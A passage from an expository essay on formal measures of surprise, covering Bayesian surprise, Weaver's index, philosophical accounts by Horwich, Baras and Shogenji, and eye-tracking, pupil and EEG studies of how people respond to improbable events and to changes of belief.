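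Frankel and Kamenica call a measure valid if it equals the value of news in some decision problem. They proved that a measure is valid exactly when it is never negative, is 0 for news that changes no credence, and gives two pieces of news the same expected total in either order. Squared change and posterior-first KL divergence are valid, but the absolute change in credence fails the order requirement. If someone with a credence of 0.5 learns the truth first, she moves by 0.5, and a later hint adds nothing. If the hint comes first and takes her to 0.25 or 0.75, she expects to move by 0.625 in total, although she ends up knowing the same thing. Prior-first KL divergence and the change in log odds also fail the order requirement.

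Failing this test is a serious defect in a measure of information, but perhaps not in a measure of surprise. *Suspense and Surprise* (Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, 2015) studies how mystery novels, game shows and sports should reveal information to entertain an audience. In its model, a period has more surprise the further the audience's belief moves from where it was in the previous period. Audiences might well enjoy a story more if it takes a roundabout route to the ending.

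Bayesian surprise has no upper limit, which is awkward when it is interpreted in terms of decisions. In the standard decision problem behind KL divergence, a forecaster states her credences and receives a penalty of −log₂ of the credence she gave to whatever proves true. Bayesian surprise is the extra penalty she would now expect if she kept her old forecast. If she gave the truth a credence of 0, the penalty is infinite, and Frankel and Kamenica note that no problem with finite payoffs would produce entropy as the cost of uncertainty. Anyone who thinks that no mistake is infinitely bad therefore has some reason to prefer a bounded measure. However, a bounded measure barely distinguishes between very improbable hypotheses. When a one-in-a-thousand hypothesis proves true, the squared change in credence is 0.998, and for a one-in-a-million hypothesis it is 0.999998, while the Bayesian surprise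 doubles from 9.97 bits to 19.93.

### The largest surprise and the largest expected surprise

A person who wants the biggest possible surprise should ask about something she thinks is almost certainly false. A person who wants the most surprise on average should ask about something she considers as likely as not. Suppose that the answer will settle the matter completely. With probability p the hypothesis proves true and the surprise is log₂(1/p). Otherwise it proves false and the surprise is log₂[1/(1 − p)]. The expected surprise is

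p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂[1/(1 − p)]

which is the entropy of the prior.

| Prior | Surprise if true (bits) | Surprise if false (bits) | Expected surprise (bits) | Share from proving true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.469 | 71% |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.014 | 0.081 | 82% |
| 0.001 | 9.97 | 0.0014 | 0.0114 | 87% |
| 0.000001 | 19.93 | 0.0000014 | 0.000021 | 93% |

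Expected surprise is highest, at 1 bit, when the prior is 0.5 and both answers are equally surprising. Each time the prior halves, the surprise of learning that the belief is true grows by only one bit, while the chance of learning this halves. About 88 independent questions with a prior of 0.001 have the same total expected surprise as one question with a prior of 0.5.

Frankel and Kamenica show that every valid measure of news has exactly one matching measure of uncertainty, whose expected fall always equals the expected amount of news. The matching measure is entropy for KL divergence and p(1 − p) for squared change, and both peak at p = 0.5.

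On a graph of entropy, or uncertainty, against credence, the surprise is the vertical distance from the tangent at the prior down to the curve at the posterior. The curve is very steep near 0, so the tangent at 0.001 reaches 9.96 bits at 0.999, where the entropy is only 0.01 bits. This gap of 9.94 bits is the surprise from the full reversal. At 0.5 the tangent is level at 1 bit, so a person who starts undecided can never be surprised by more than 1 bit. Measures built in this way are called Bregman divergences. Chodrow (2025), in *Equivalence of Informations Characterizes Bregman Divergences*, proved that they are the only divergences for which two common ways of measuring the information in a weighted collection of points always agree.

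### How far does surprise concentrate on reversals?

Suppose the observer draws and examines one coin from each of a thousand bags like the first. On average, she finds one two-headed coin, which gives her 9.97 bits of surprise, and 999 fair ones, which give her 1.44 bits altogether. About 87% of her expected surprise comes from the one coin that reverses her belief. This share slowly approaches 100% as the prior shrinks, and is only 93% at a prior of one in a million.

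The reversal's share of the total surprise depends heavily on the measure. By squared change, the one reversal contributes 0.998 and the 999 confirmations contribute 0.001 in total, so the reversal's share is 99.9%. By the absolute size of the change, its share is exactly half, because one credence moves by 0.999 and the other 999 move by 0.001 each. With prior-first KL divergence or log odds, the share is undefined, because every inspection ends in certainty and therefore produces infinite surprise.

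The concentration of surprise in reversals is also limited to questions on which the observer was nearly sure of the answer. If she tosses a fair coin twelve times after emptying the thousand bags, each toss settles an even-odds question and gives her 1 bit. The tosses produce 12 bits of surprise without any reversal, more than the 11.4 bits she could expect from all the bags.

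## What separates a surprising event from a merely improbable one?

John and Lisa Robinson of Tennessee won $533 million in a lottery that gave each ticket one chance in 292 million. Someone who reads this news raises her credence in their win from almost 0 to almost 1. The formula for Bayesian surprise assigns this change about 28 bits, nearly three times as many as a change from 0.001 to 0.999. Yet if she has never met the Robinsons, she has no reason to be surprised. In *What Makes Something Surprising?*, Baras and Na'aman compare the news to learning that a tree has exactly 10,581 leaves.

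Beliefs can change just as much in ordinary conversation. In the blog post *Strong Evidence is Common*, Mark Xu gives the example of telling someone his name. He puts the prior odds that a person's name is Mark Xu at 1 to 1,000,000, and guesses that the listener would afterwards bet at 20 to 1 that his driver's license says "Mark Xu". These odds imply a likelihood ratio of 20,000,000, or about 24 bits of evidence. The listener carries on with the conversation even though her credence has risen from 0.000001 to 0.952, a Bayesian surprise of 18.7 bits.

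Some readers of Xu's post felt tricked, and Duncan Sabien replied that a mere assertion could not provide 24 bits. Rob Bensinger answered that the two sets of odds determine the strength of the evidence, and Ronny Fernandez asked Sabien which of the two he thought was wrong. It is hard to argue that either is wrong by enough to matter. Even if the listener would bet only at 2 to 1, the assertion still provides 21 bits.

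Suppose one stranger in 21 gives a false name, and false names are as varied as real ones. A man with a different name will then say "Mark Xu" only if he is lying, and even then only one time in a million. The likelihood ratio is 20 × 1,000,000. The million, worth 19.9 bits of evidence, comes from the number of names a liar could have picked, while the 20, worth 4.3 bits, comes from people's honesty. Another commenter, Guy Srinivasan, suspected that the possibility of bad faith looks tiny when measured in bits but may be the most important thing to settle.

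Marcello Herreshoff objected that huge likelihood ratios are common when evidence makes an obscure hypothesis worth considering, but much rarer when it makes a probable one nearly certain. For example, if one person in 1,000 is an identity thief with a perfectly forged license, no inspection of licenses can raise the listener's credence above 99.9%. He may well be right, but the puzzle remains, because making an obscure hypothesis worth considering already produces a large Bayesian surprise.

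*Weak Evidence is Common*, partly a parody of Xu's post, gives the example of asking a stranger whether he is evil. His "no" provides at most one bit of evidence, since evil people also say no. A stated name is stronger evidence because a liar has a million false names to choose from, rather than the single false answer to a yes-or-no question.

### Outcomes and processes

In the name example, the listener puts the odds of the stranger telling the truth at 20 to 1 both before and after he speaks. So her Bayesian surprise is 0 if her hypotheses are about his honesty, but 18.7 bits if they are about his name.

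Now suppose he says his name is Lee Kuan Yew, the name of Singapore's first prime minister. A commenter on Xu's post would find this suspicious. Assume that one stranger in a million has this name too, but that liars, who like famous names, give it one time in a thousand. The odds that he is honest then fall from 20 to 1 in favor to 50 to 1 against.

| What the stranger says | Surprise about his name (bits) | Surprise about his honesty (bits) |
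|---|---|---|
| "Mark Xu" | 18.7 | 0 |
| "Lee Kuan Yew" | 0.25 | 4.2 |

Only the last column ranks the two answers as most people would. The first column is about the outcome (which name he has), and the second is about the process that produced what the listener heard. To get the right order, she has to leave his name out of her hypotheses, not just add the process to them. If she tracks both his name and his honesty, "Mark Xu" produces 19.0 bits and "Lee Kuan Yew" 4.6, which is the wrong order again.

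But we need a reason to leave it out. She does learn his name, and if she were looking for a lost brother called Mark Xu, she would care about little else. We can calculate Bayesian surprise for any set of hypotheses, but the formula doesn't determine which set to use. We can read the theories of surprise below as attempts to make that choice or to avoid it.

### Weaver's surprise index

The American mathematician Warren Weaver avoided hypotheses about processes altogether. In a 1948 article, *Probability, Rarity, Interest, and Surprise*, he proposed that a rare event is surprising only if it is rare compared with the other things that could have happened. His surprise index takes the probability that an outcome should be expected to have, on average, and divides it by the probability of the outcome that occurred:

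surprise index = Σ p² / p(outcome that occurred)

In a lottery with equal chances, every ticket has an index of 1, so no winner is surprising. The index also works well for counts. *A surprising result about surprise index* (Cook, 2024) presents Redheffer's 1951 result for events that happen independently at a steady average rate, such as calls to a switchboard. If the average count λ is large, the index's numerator is about 1/(2√(πλ)), which is 0.028 for an average of 100 calls an hour. Exactly 100 calls in an hour has a probability of only 0.04 but an index of 0.7, while 130 calls has an index of about 49.

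However, the index depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Suppose a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row. Among the 1,024 possible sequences, this one has an index of 1, like all the others. If we record only the number of heads, ten heads has an index of 180.

How we divide the outcomes matters in lotteries too. Suppose a syndicate holds half of a million tickets, 500,000 other people hold one each, and one of those people wins. The expected probability is about 0.25, almost all of it from the syndicate's chance of winning. Dividing that by the winner's one-in-a-million chance gives an index of 250,000. But Weaver's defender can count everyone outside the syndicate as a single outcome with a probability of one half, which gives an index of 1. That is surely the right way to count, though the definition of the index gives no reason to prefer it.

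### Horwich's rival explanation

In *Probability and Evidence* (1982), the philosopher Paul Horwich held that improbability alone does not make an event surprising. The event must also make the observer's assumptions about the circumstances, under which it was improbable, substantially less credible. This happens when some alternative to those assumptions, which seemed implausible but not hopeless, would have made the event likely.

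Ten heads from the coin in the bag pass this test, because the two-headed coin would make them certain and the observer loses about half her confidence that the coin is fair. A particular mixed sequence fails because it gives her no reason to doubt that the coin is fair. Horwich's criterion and Bayesian surprise agree here, provided that her hypotheses are about the coin.

The criterion also distinguishes between lottery winners. Suppose an organizer's wife holds one ticket in a million, and an observer assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to his having rigged the draw for her. If she wins, that probability rises to 0.99, a Bayesian surprise of 13.1 bits. If a stranger wins, the surprise is 0.00014 bits. A commenter on the forum post *Guess again* similarly contrasts one of 100,000 equally probable events with someone winning a lottery ten times in a row.

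Baras (2019), in *Why Do Certain States of Affairs Call Out for Explanation?*, argues that Horwich's wording contains two different accounts of what makes an event striking. On the first, an event is striking if it casts doubt on the observer's assumptions. On the second, it is striking if some competing hypothesis would make it probable. Either can hold without the other. For example, suppose an event with a probability of 0.001 lowers the observer's credence in the assumptions from 0.9 to 0.5. The event's probability if the assumptions are false is still only 0.005, so it is striking on the first account but not on the second. Horwich told Baras that the first account is his official one.

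Baras objects that the first account gets things backwards. On Baras's view, if a die lands on five ten times in a row, we doubt that it is fair because the run seems to need an explanation, not the other way around. A Bayesian can reply that neither the doubt nor the need for an explanation comes first. The run is far more probable if the die is loaded than if it is fair, and this is why we both doubt the die and look for an explanation.

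Against the second account, Baras points out that for any sequence, some hypothesis makes it probable. A magician who controls the die might be as fond of 1642346124 as of 5555555555. Excluding improbable hypotheses doesn't solve the problem if we use fixed cutoffs, because the probability of an event given a hypothesis can't exceed the probability of the event divided by the probability of the hypothesis. If improbable events are those with a probability below 0.001, and acceptable hypotheses are those with a probability above 0.01, then no acceptable hypothesis can give an improbable event a probability above 0.1, which is not high.

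The remedy works better if we compare the alternative's prior probability with the probability of the result by chance, instead of with a fixed number. A prior of 0.001 for the two-headed coin was enough because ten heads from a fair coin is about equally improbable. Baras accepts that the terms must be relative in this way. The magician then poses no problem. If he might be controlling the coin but has no favorite among the 1,024 sequences, each sequence is as probable with him as without him, so no result is evidence of his presence. If instead half of all magicians would choose ten heads, that run multiplies the odds on a magician by 512, while any other sequence roughly halves them. Orderly sequences are surprising because the alternatives we take seriously tend to make them more probable than chance does.

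Baras's deeper complaint is that this gives the right answers for the wrong reason. Many philosophers want an event's strikingness to be an independent reason to think it has an explanation. But if Bayes' theorem has already raised our credence that the die is loaded, strikingness adds nothing. I think Horwich's defenders should agree. Baras reports that Horwich himself ended up denying that surprising predictions support a theory more strongly because they are surprising.

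The case is harder when someone suspects that something is wrong with a die before she has any idea what it might be. Bayes' theorem can't raise her credence in a hypothesis she hasn't thought of. She can reserve some credence for "something else", but she can't calculate how probable the evidence would be if that were true. Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid discuss a related problem in physics in *Unification and Surprise*. Newton's inverse square law explained all three of Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which had seemed unconnected, and the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell took this surprising agreement as a sign of truth. Castellani and colleagues think such surprise can support a theory, but only if scientists had good grounds to expect that no single theory would fit. If they were surprised because they didn't know how easy such theories are to construct, their surprise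 doesn't support the theory.

### Coincidences and discoveries

Horwich's condition that the alternative must not be too improbable implies that some coincidences are not surprising. People call these events coincidences precisely because they can't believe the alternative, yet the events often amaze them.

*Randomness and Coincidences* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2001) measures the size of a coincidence by the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which compares the event's probability under a process containing some regularity with its probability under a random one. In the paper's example, meeting four people who were all born on October 4 is no less probable by chance than meeting four people born on particular dates scattered over the year, but it is a much bigger coincidence because some regularities would make it likely.

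*From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2007) also takes the prior into account. It describes a coincidence as an event that supports an alternative to the theory a person currently favors, but may not support it enough to overcome its low prior. *Causes, Coincidences, and Theories* (Griffiths, 2004) more bluntly calls a coincidence support for a hypothesis that one finally decides is false.

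Take the birthdays, and let the regularity be simply that something ensures that all four people share a birthday, whatever the date. The four matching dates then have a probability of 1/365, compared with 1/365⁴ by chance. The likelihood ratio is 365³, or 25.5 bits. What the observer should conclude depends on what the something is:

| Alternative to chance | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Bayesian surprise (bits) |
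|---|---|---|---|
| A host invited people who share a birthday | 1 : 1,000,000 | 49 : 1 | 19.4 |
| The stars draw such people together | 1 : 1,000,000,000,000 | 1 : 21,000 | 0.001 |

The evidence is equally strong for both alternatives, but the first is a discovery and the second leaves a mere coincidence. The Bayesian surprise of the coincidence is practically zero. If people are amazed anyway, their amazement follows the likelihood ratio rather than the change in their beliefs. Griffiths and Tenenbaum concluded from their experiments that people judge the strength of coincidences accurately, and that superstitions come from giving too much credence to strange new causes. People who do this really change their beliefs, so they do experience Bayesian surprise.

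The cholera outbreak of 1854, which killed more than 500 people in London in a fortnight, led to a discovery. The physician John Snow found that the victims' homes clustered tightly around a water pump on Broad Street. He had already begun to argue that bad air did not spread cholera, so he was readier than most of his colleagues to accept that the pump was to blame. By contrast, Londoners in the Second World War believed that German flying bombs fell in clusters, but after the war R. D. Clarke, who worked for an insurance company, divided part of south London into small squares, counted the bombs in each, and found that the counts matched what chance would produce. The main problem with the Londoners' belief was that there had been hardly any evidence of clustering, rather than that the prior was low.

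A lottery result can prompt both kinds of alternative. On September 11, 2002, a year after the attacks on the World Trade Center, a three-digit New York State lottery drew 9-1-1. The chance was 1 in 1,000, the same as for any other three digits. The lottery authorities took one alternative seriously enough to open an internal investigation. A psychologist suggested another, telling a newspaper that New Yorkers might have caused the result by all thinking of the same thing.

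### Surprise without doubt

The birthday example shows that people can be amazed by an event whose Bayesian surprise is tiny. Harker (2012) argues in *A Surprise for Horwich (and Some Advocates of the Fine-Tuning Argument)* that Horwich's definition misses important features of surprise. His main objection, as Baras explains it, is that we can rule out every alternative and still be surprised. Suppose an infallible oracle announces that a die is fair, and it then lands on five ten times in a row. The run is unsurprising by Horwich's definition because it no longer casts doubt on anything, yet most people would be more surprised than ever.

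In Tom Stoppard's play *Rosencrantz and Guildenstern Are Dead*, a coin lands heads 92 times in a row. The philosopher Martin Smith argues that if the coin is fair, surprise would be irrational, a conclusion Harker finds absurd. No single head is surprising, the tosses are independent, and Smith holds that independent unsurprising events can't add up to a surprising one. Baras and Na'aman reject that last principle because someone can expect heads as much as tails on each toss without expecting 92 heads as much as any other number of heads.

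Baras replies to Harker differently, by separating the feeling of surprise from the need for an explanation. A lottery winner is amazed but has no reason to suspect anything. A person who has seen a thousand heads in a row isn't surprised by the next one, yet the run still needs explaining. Horwich's definition fits the need for an explanation, and by that standard the oracle's die is not a counterexample, because the die's run was a coincidence.

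It is also doubtful that anyone can imagine being so certain. A fair coin lands heads 92 times in a row about once in 5 × 10²⁷ attempts. An observer who began with a credence of one in a trillion trillion that the coin always lands heads would have a credence of 0.9998 after seeing such a run. To stay confident that the coin is fair, she would have to trust the oracle more than anyone trusts anything. If we feel surprised when we picture the scene, it may be because we don't believe the story's premise.

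Harker's replacement, in Baras and Na'aman's summary, is that surprises are improbable events that go against our expectations. Most people had never thought about the Robinsons, so they arguably didn't expect them to lose. But most people have never thought about finding a pink elephant in a botanical garden either, and that would be extremely surprising. To include the elephant, Harker has to count expectations that a person would express only if asked. The Robinsons' win then counts as a surprise too, because anyone asked beforehand would have said that they would lose. The philosopher George Schlesinger had earlier proposed that a surprising event must belong to an improbable kind. His proposal handles both cases, since somebody was bound to win and elephants of any color are rare in gardens, but it needs a rule for sorting events into kinds, as Weaver's index did.

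Cosmic fine-tuning is a test case for these theories. Life could not have existed if the strong nuclear force or the universe's expansion rate after the Big Bang had been slightly different. Some philosophers infer a designer from this, and others infer many universes. By Horwich's criterion, the fine-tuning is surprising only to people who already give such an alternative enough credence to compete with chance, and the two sides disagree about whether to give it that much. Harker concludes that defenders of these arguments have no right to attach significance to our surprise. Baras thinks, more cautiously, that the failure of Horwich's accounts leaves open whether fine-tuning needs an explanation but makes the arguments hard to assess.

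### Unexpected inaccuracy

According to Shogenji's *Surprise, Inaccuracy and Explanation*, an outcome is surprising if the forecast was more inaccurate than the forecaster had reason to expect. In a fair lottery, a forecast that gives every ticket the same chance is equally inaccurate whichever ticket wins. The forecaster knew in advance how inaccurate it would be, so no winner is surprising.

The proposal also explains why two results that are about equally improbable can differ in how surprising they are. The probability of exactly 53 heads in 100 tosses is 0.067, and the probability of four heads in four tosses is 0.063. The first result is 3 heads away from the expected number, which is less than the average distance of about 4. The second is more surprising because it is 2 heads away, when the average distance is only 0.75.

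A sequence of ten tosses that alternates perfectly between heads and tails poses a difficulty. It contains exactly five heads, which matches the forecast, but it would make most people suspicious. Shogenji could reply that we should forecast the number of changes from one face to the other, which is nine against an expected 4.5. This works, but we again have to decide which feature of the outcome to look at. I see no way to decide except by asking which features a plausible rival process would affect, and that brings back Horwich's alternatives.

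### Does it have to matter?

Baras and Na'aman argue that these theories all make the same mistake of having surprise depend only on probabilities, beliefs and expectations. They propose that surprise is fitting to the extent that a person rightly did not expect something and it is significant to her. They are asking when surprise is justified, and they complain that Shogenji, among others, leaves it unclear whether he is explaining what justifies surprise or what causes it.

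They support their account with variations on the Robinsons' win, each surprising because it is significant in a different way. The win has personal significance if the Robinsons are your friends, and moral significance if they had vowed to give the money to the search for a Covid vaccine and a vaccine resulted. It has epistemic significance if Nostradamus predicted it, and aesthetic significance if they won the $533 million on their 53rd anniversary with the 533rd ticket they had ever bought, filled out at 5:33 p.m. Bayesian surprise about how the world works accounts only for the Nostradamus case.

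A critic can reply that friends of the Robinsons are merely happier than strangers, not more surprised. Baras and Na'aman answer that the emotion of surprise itself should be stronger for someone who wins a million dollars than for someone who wins one dollar at the same odds. This appeals to an intuition the critic may not share. They also have no rule for weighing the two ingredients against each other, so they can't say whether winning €1,000,000 with one chance in a thousand is more surprising than winning €1,000 with one chance in a million.

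Their account does offer a way to decide which outcomes to group together. Suppose you hold most of the tickets in a lottery of a thousand, and number 822, one of yours, wins. That number was improbable and it made you rich, but any of your other tickets would have done the same. Only the difference between winning and losing matters, and you expected to win. For the same reason, the listener who meets Mark Xu can ignore his exact name, unless it matters to her, as it would if he might be her brother.

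An especially awkward example for any theory of surprise based on probability comes from mathematics. In the infinite sum 0.01 + 0.001 + 0.0002 + 0.00003 + 0.000005 + 0.0000008 + …, the digits come from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The total is exactly 1/89. Many people find this surprising, but it has a probability of 1 because it is a mathematical truth. An ideal Bayesian was already certain of it, so her Bayesian surprise is 0.

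## Does Bayesian surprise match what people find surprising?

Philosophers mostly test theories of surprise against their own reactions to imaginary cases. Psychologists and neuroscientists have compared Bayesian surprise with where people look, how much their pupils widen and how their brains respond to an event. These are indirect signs of surprise, because unsurprising things also affect them.

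### Where people look

Itti and Baldi published their definition with an experiment on eye movements. They used 50 video clips, about 25 minutes in total, of crowded outdoor scenes, video games, and television news, sports and commercials. Eight people watched the clips, with four viewers per clip, while a camera tracked their gaze. The eight people made 10,192 saccades, which are quick jumps of the eye from one point to another.

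A computer program calculated the Bayesian surprise of each part of the picture from moment to moment. Its hypotheses were simple models of a small patch of the image, and its data came from 72 detectors of features such as color, orientation and motion. The viewers tended to look where the program's surprise was above average, especially when several of them looked at the same place at the same time:

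| Viewers who chose the place | Saccades | Share going to places of above-average surprise |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10,192 | 72% |
| At least two | 7,948 | 76% |
| At least three | 5,565 | 80% |
| All four | 2,951 | 84% |

Random glances would probably score below 50%, because the few places in the picture with high surprise pulled the average above the level at most points.

Itti and Baldi also tested five rival measures. They recorded each measure's values at the points where people looked and at random points, and scored the measure by the KL divergence between the two sets of values. Surprise scored nearly 20% higher than the next best measure, saliency, which picks out features that are outliers. It scored 60% higher than entropy, the best of the measures that ignore change over time. These percentages compare scores, not the number of eye movements predicted. A map based on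 where the other three viewers were looking did better than all six measures, so the surprise program missed something in the clips that attracted people's eyes.

Given how Bayesian surprise is defined, we would expect it to predict gaze better than saliency does. A light that blinks steadily against a still background remains an outlier for as long as it blinks, but it is surprising only for a moment. Randomly colored pixels, like television snow, also soon stop being surprising. The experiment shows that a change of belief predicts gaze better than motion or contrast does. However, none of the five rival measures was surprisal, which measures how improbable a patch is under the program's own models, so improbability might have predicted gaze just as well.

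The program also did not model events. If a referee in a sports clip reached for a red card, the program would detect some movement and a patch of red, while a viewer who knew the rules might change her mind about who would win. People's eyes may follow both kinds of surprise, but this experiment measured only surprise at visual features such as movement and color.

### Children's pupils

Pupils widen in dim light and when people are aroused or paying attention, and many researchers use this widening as a sign of surprise. Colantonio, Bascandziev and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing the Error in My “Bayes”*, analyzed data from 94 children aged six to nine who were learning about water displacement. On each trial, a child saw two balls and judged which would raise the water more when held under. Only the ball's size matters, but many children think that its weight or material does.

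The children first answered questions without learning the results. From these answers, Colantonio and colleagues estimated how strongly each child believed in each of four rules: size, material, mass or random guessing. They then used Bayes' theorem to calculate how each result in the next phase should change the child's beliefs. They compared the result's surprisal and Bayesian surprise with the size of the child's pupils.

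The two measures can differ on which of two children is more surprised by the same result. Suppose one child is 99% sure that the heavier ball wins and gives the other 1% to the size rule, while a second child gives 80% to the weight rule and 20% to the size rule. The smaller, heavier ball then loses. Because the children allow for some mistakes, this result has a probability of 0.1 under the weight rule and 0.9 under the size rule.

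| Credence in the weight rule | Surprisal (bits) | Bayesian surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 99%, falling to 92% | 3.21 | 0.15 |
| 80%, falling to 31% | 1.94 | 0.82 |

The first child's expectation failed more badly, but the second child changed her mind more.

The experiment also tested whether it mattered when children stated their expectations. Children were randomly assigned either to predict each result before seeing it or to say afterward what they had expected. Among those who predicted, pupil size had a correlation of 0.07 with Bayesian surprise (p = 0.004) and 0.03 with surprisal (not significant). Among the others, both correlations were practically zero.

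A correlation of 0.07 means that Bayesian surprise accounted for about half a percent of the variation in pupil size. On the ten trials when most of the learning happened, the correlation rose to 0.12, or about 1.4% of the variation. It is also doubtful that Bayesian surprise predicted pupil size better than surprisal did. The paper reports a significant difference between the two correlations (z = 2.98), but a standard test on the published figures gives a z of only about 1.4. For the 75 children who began with a wrong theory, the paper reports no significant difference between the correlations.

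The children whose pupils followed Bayesian surprise more closely also tended to learn more like an ideal Bayesian (r = 0.27). In the published peer review of Colantonio and colleagues, one reviewer thought this sounded circular, since Bayesian surprise is calculated from the prior and the posterior. The other reviewer pointed out that the main analysis pooled trials from all the children and so might hide differences between them.

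The difference between the two groups, if it is real, is the most interesting result for the definition, because the formula depends only on the prior and the posterior and so gives the same surprise whether or not a child has just made a prediction. Colantonio and colleagues suggest that predicting makes children use what they already believe. Changing a belief that a person has not called to mind may produce little surprise, which would also explain why strangers are hardly surprised to hear that the Robinsons won the lottery.

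*Developing Conflict Monitoring Abilities Predict Children's Revision of an Intuitive Theory* also found small effects. Children's pupils widened more after wrong predictions than right ones at ages seven, eight and nine (standardized effects between 0.06 and 0.18), but not at age five. A wrong prediction usually involves both an improbable result and a change of belief, so this comparison can't separate their effects on pupil size.

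### Improbable events that teach nothing

To separate improbability from belief change, an experiment needs improbable events that give people no reason to change their minds. *Dissociable effects of surprise and model update in parietal and anterior cingulate cortex* (O'Reilly, Schüffelgen and colleagues, 2013) reports such an experiment. Seventeen adults had to look as quickly as possible at a dot that appeared somewhere on a circle. The colored dots clustered around one position for 10 to 20 trials, then changed color and clustered around a new position. On a quarter of the trials the dot was gray and could appear anywhere, and the participants knew that gray dots did not help predict where later dots would be.

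Suppose the circle has 12 equal sectors and all the colored dots in a run fall in one of them. Under the expectations a participant forms during that run, a dot has a probability of about 0.021 of landing in each of the other sectors, which is a surprisal of 5.6 bits. If a dot does land in one of them, she should keep expecting the old position if the dot is gray, but give up her old expectations at once if it has a new color.

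Participants took longer to reach both kinds of unexpected dot, but their eyes stayed longer on the dot only when it began a new run. Their pupils widened with surprisal, between about 0.5 and 0.9 seconds after the dot appeared, and narrowed with the KL divergence, between about 0.7 and 1.2 seconds. O'Reilly and colleagues had not expected the narrowing, so they ran a second experiment on 18 people, without the colors and eye movements, and found a very similar pattern. In brain scans, surprisal was correlated with activity in the posterior parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, and the KL divergence with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, near the front.

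So when beliefs changed more, the children's pupils were wider and the adults' were narrower. O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that pupils widen with uncertainty rather than with learning itself. In their task, the dot that signaled a change also showed the new position, so participants became less uncertain as they learned. The two studies also used KL divergence differently, since the adults' compared predictions about the next dot, which makes it a form of postdictive surprise, while the children's compared credences in rules.

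Another experiment favors surprisal as the explanation of pupil size. In *Pupil diameter encodes the idiosyncratic, cognitive complexity of belief updating*, people predicted which side a tone would come from, and a Bayesian model estimated their beliefs on each trial. The pupil's response to a tone followed the tone's surprisal, and the pupil's size before the tone followed the strength of the person's belief. Pupil size is therefore poor evidence that people experience Bayesian surprise as surprise, though it clearly reacts to something related to Bayesian surprise.

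### Brain waves

Electrodes on the scalp can follow the brain's response to an event within a fraction of a second. The best-known response to unexpected events is the P300, a positive voltage that peaks roughly 300 milliseconds or more after the event. Its earlier part, the P3a, is strongest towards the front of the head, and its later part, the P3b, is strongest towards the back.

Kolossa, Kopp and Fingscheidt (2015), in *A Computational Analysis of the Bayesian Brain*, recorded these waves while people saw four balls from a hidden urn and then had to say which of two types it was. The more common type made up 90% of the urns in some conditions and 70% in others, and the colors of the balls gave either strong or weak evidence about the type. Each of the four combinations had 50 episodes.

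Kolossa and colleagues matched three quantities to three parts of the response:

| Part of the response | Time after the ball (milliseconds) | Best match |
|---|---|---|
| P3a | 356 | Change in beliefs about the urn (Bayesian surprise) |
| P3b | 380 | Improbability of the ball (surprisal) |
| Slow wave | 504 | Change in predictions about the next ball (postdictive surprise) |

The fit improved when the model allowed people to distort probabilities, as they do in many experiments on decisions, and improved again when the distortion could differ from person to person. Kolossa and colleagues put the probability that the models with individual distortion are the most common in the population at 0.92 to 0.99. Those probabilities come from comparing different amounts of distortion, so they don't show how much better each kind of surprise fit its wave than the other two did. The average participant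 was also less certain than she would be if she followed Bayes' theorem, so even the wave that matched Bayesian surprise matched a distorted version of it.

The results of O'Reilly and colleagues roughly agree with those of Kolossa and colleagues. *Frontal cortex tracks surprise separately for different sensory modalities* summarizes the pattern by linking Bayesian surprise to responses towards the front of the brain and surprisal to responses further back. It also describes a dispute about terminology, in which some researchers call the KL divergence "model updating" and use "surprise" only for surprisal.

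*An event-related potentials account of brain predictive coding*, a review by Gómez, Arjona and colleagues (2026), makes the division less clear. It discusses experiments in which an arrow indicates where a sound will come from. The arrow was right 50%, 68% or 86% of the time, depending on the block. The P3b was larger when the arrow was wrong, and the difference grew as the arrow became more reliable. A Bayesian model's trial-by-trial estimate of each participant's surprise correlated with both the P3a and the P3b.

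The trial-by-trial result comes from *Tracking the Time Course of Bayesian Inference With Event-Related Potentials*, which calls the quantity "surprise", while the review calls it "Bayesian surprise". The analysis included only one such quantity, so the experiment could not show whether improbability or belief change was responsible. Gómez and colleagues also accept that attention is hard to rule out as an explanation, because a reliable arrow makes people attend to one side and a sound from the other side forces them to shift.

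### The same wave, more learning or less

Nassar, Bruckner and Frank (2019), in *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*, found that a larger P300 does not always go with more learning, as it should if the wave reflected how much people change their beliefs. Their 39 participants played a game in which an invisible cannon fired balls outwards from the center of a circle, and they had to place a shield where they expected the next ball.

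In one condition the cannon stayed still for a while and then suddenly turned. A ball far from the shield was a sign that the cannon had turned, so players should move the shield towards it. In the other condition the cannon drifted slowly, and an occasional stray ball landed at random. A ball far from the shield was probably a stray, so players should mostly ignore it.

The players did roughly this. A ball's surprise, measured by the estimated probability of a turn or a stray, had almost no overall effect on how far they moved the shield relative to their error (a regression coefficient of 0.03, with a standard error of 0.03). But surprise increased learning when the cannon could turn and reduced it when balls could stray, a sharp difference between the conditions (0.71, with a standard error of 0.07). The P300 was larger after both kinds of surprising ball. A larger P300 predicted more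 learning in the first condition and less in the second, most clearly in the people who adjusted their behavior most.

Nassar and colleagues conclude that the P300 signals surprise and that later processes determine the response to it. This counts against Bayesian surprise if the player's hypotheses are about where the cannon points, since a stray ball barely changes those beliefs. But she also has beliefs about what has just happened. Suppose one ball in ten is a stray in one condition, and the cannon turns before one shot in ten in the other. In either condition, a distant ball may raise her credence in the rare event from 0.1 to nearly 1, a Bayesian surprise of about 3.3 bits.

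A brain wave that tracked beliefs about the kind of event would therefore be equally large in both conditions, but its relation to learning would reverse. The experiment can't distinguish such a wave from a response to improbability. As with the stranger who gives his name, we have to choose the hypotheses before we can get a prediction from the formula, and an unexpected result may be evidence against our choice of hypotheses rather than against the formula.

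Overall, the brain studies are good evidence that people respond separately to improbability and to changes of belief. They are much weaker evidence about which of the two should be called "surprise", because they compare the formulas with voltages and blood flow rather than with how surprised people say they feel. *Unveiling the Aha! moment*, which simulates sudden insight, uses Bayesian surprise as a stand-in for the feeling of surprise. It cites links to pupil size, but the pupil results conflict, so they are weak support for this choice.

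### A machine that looks for surprises

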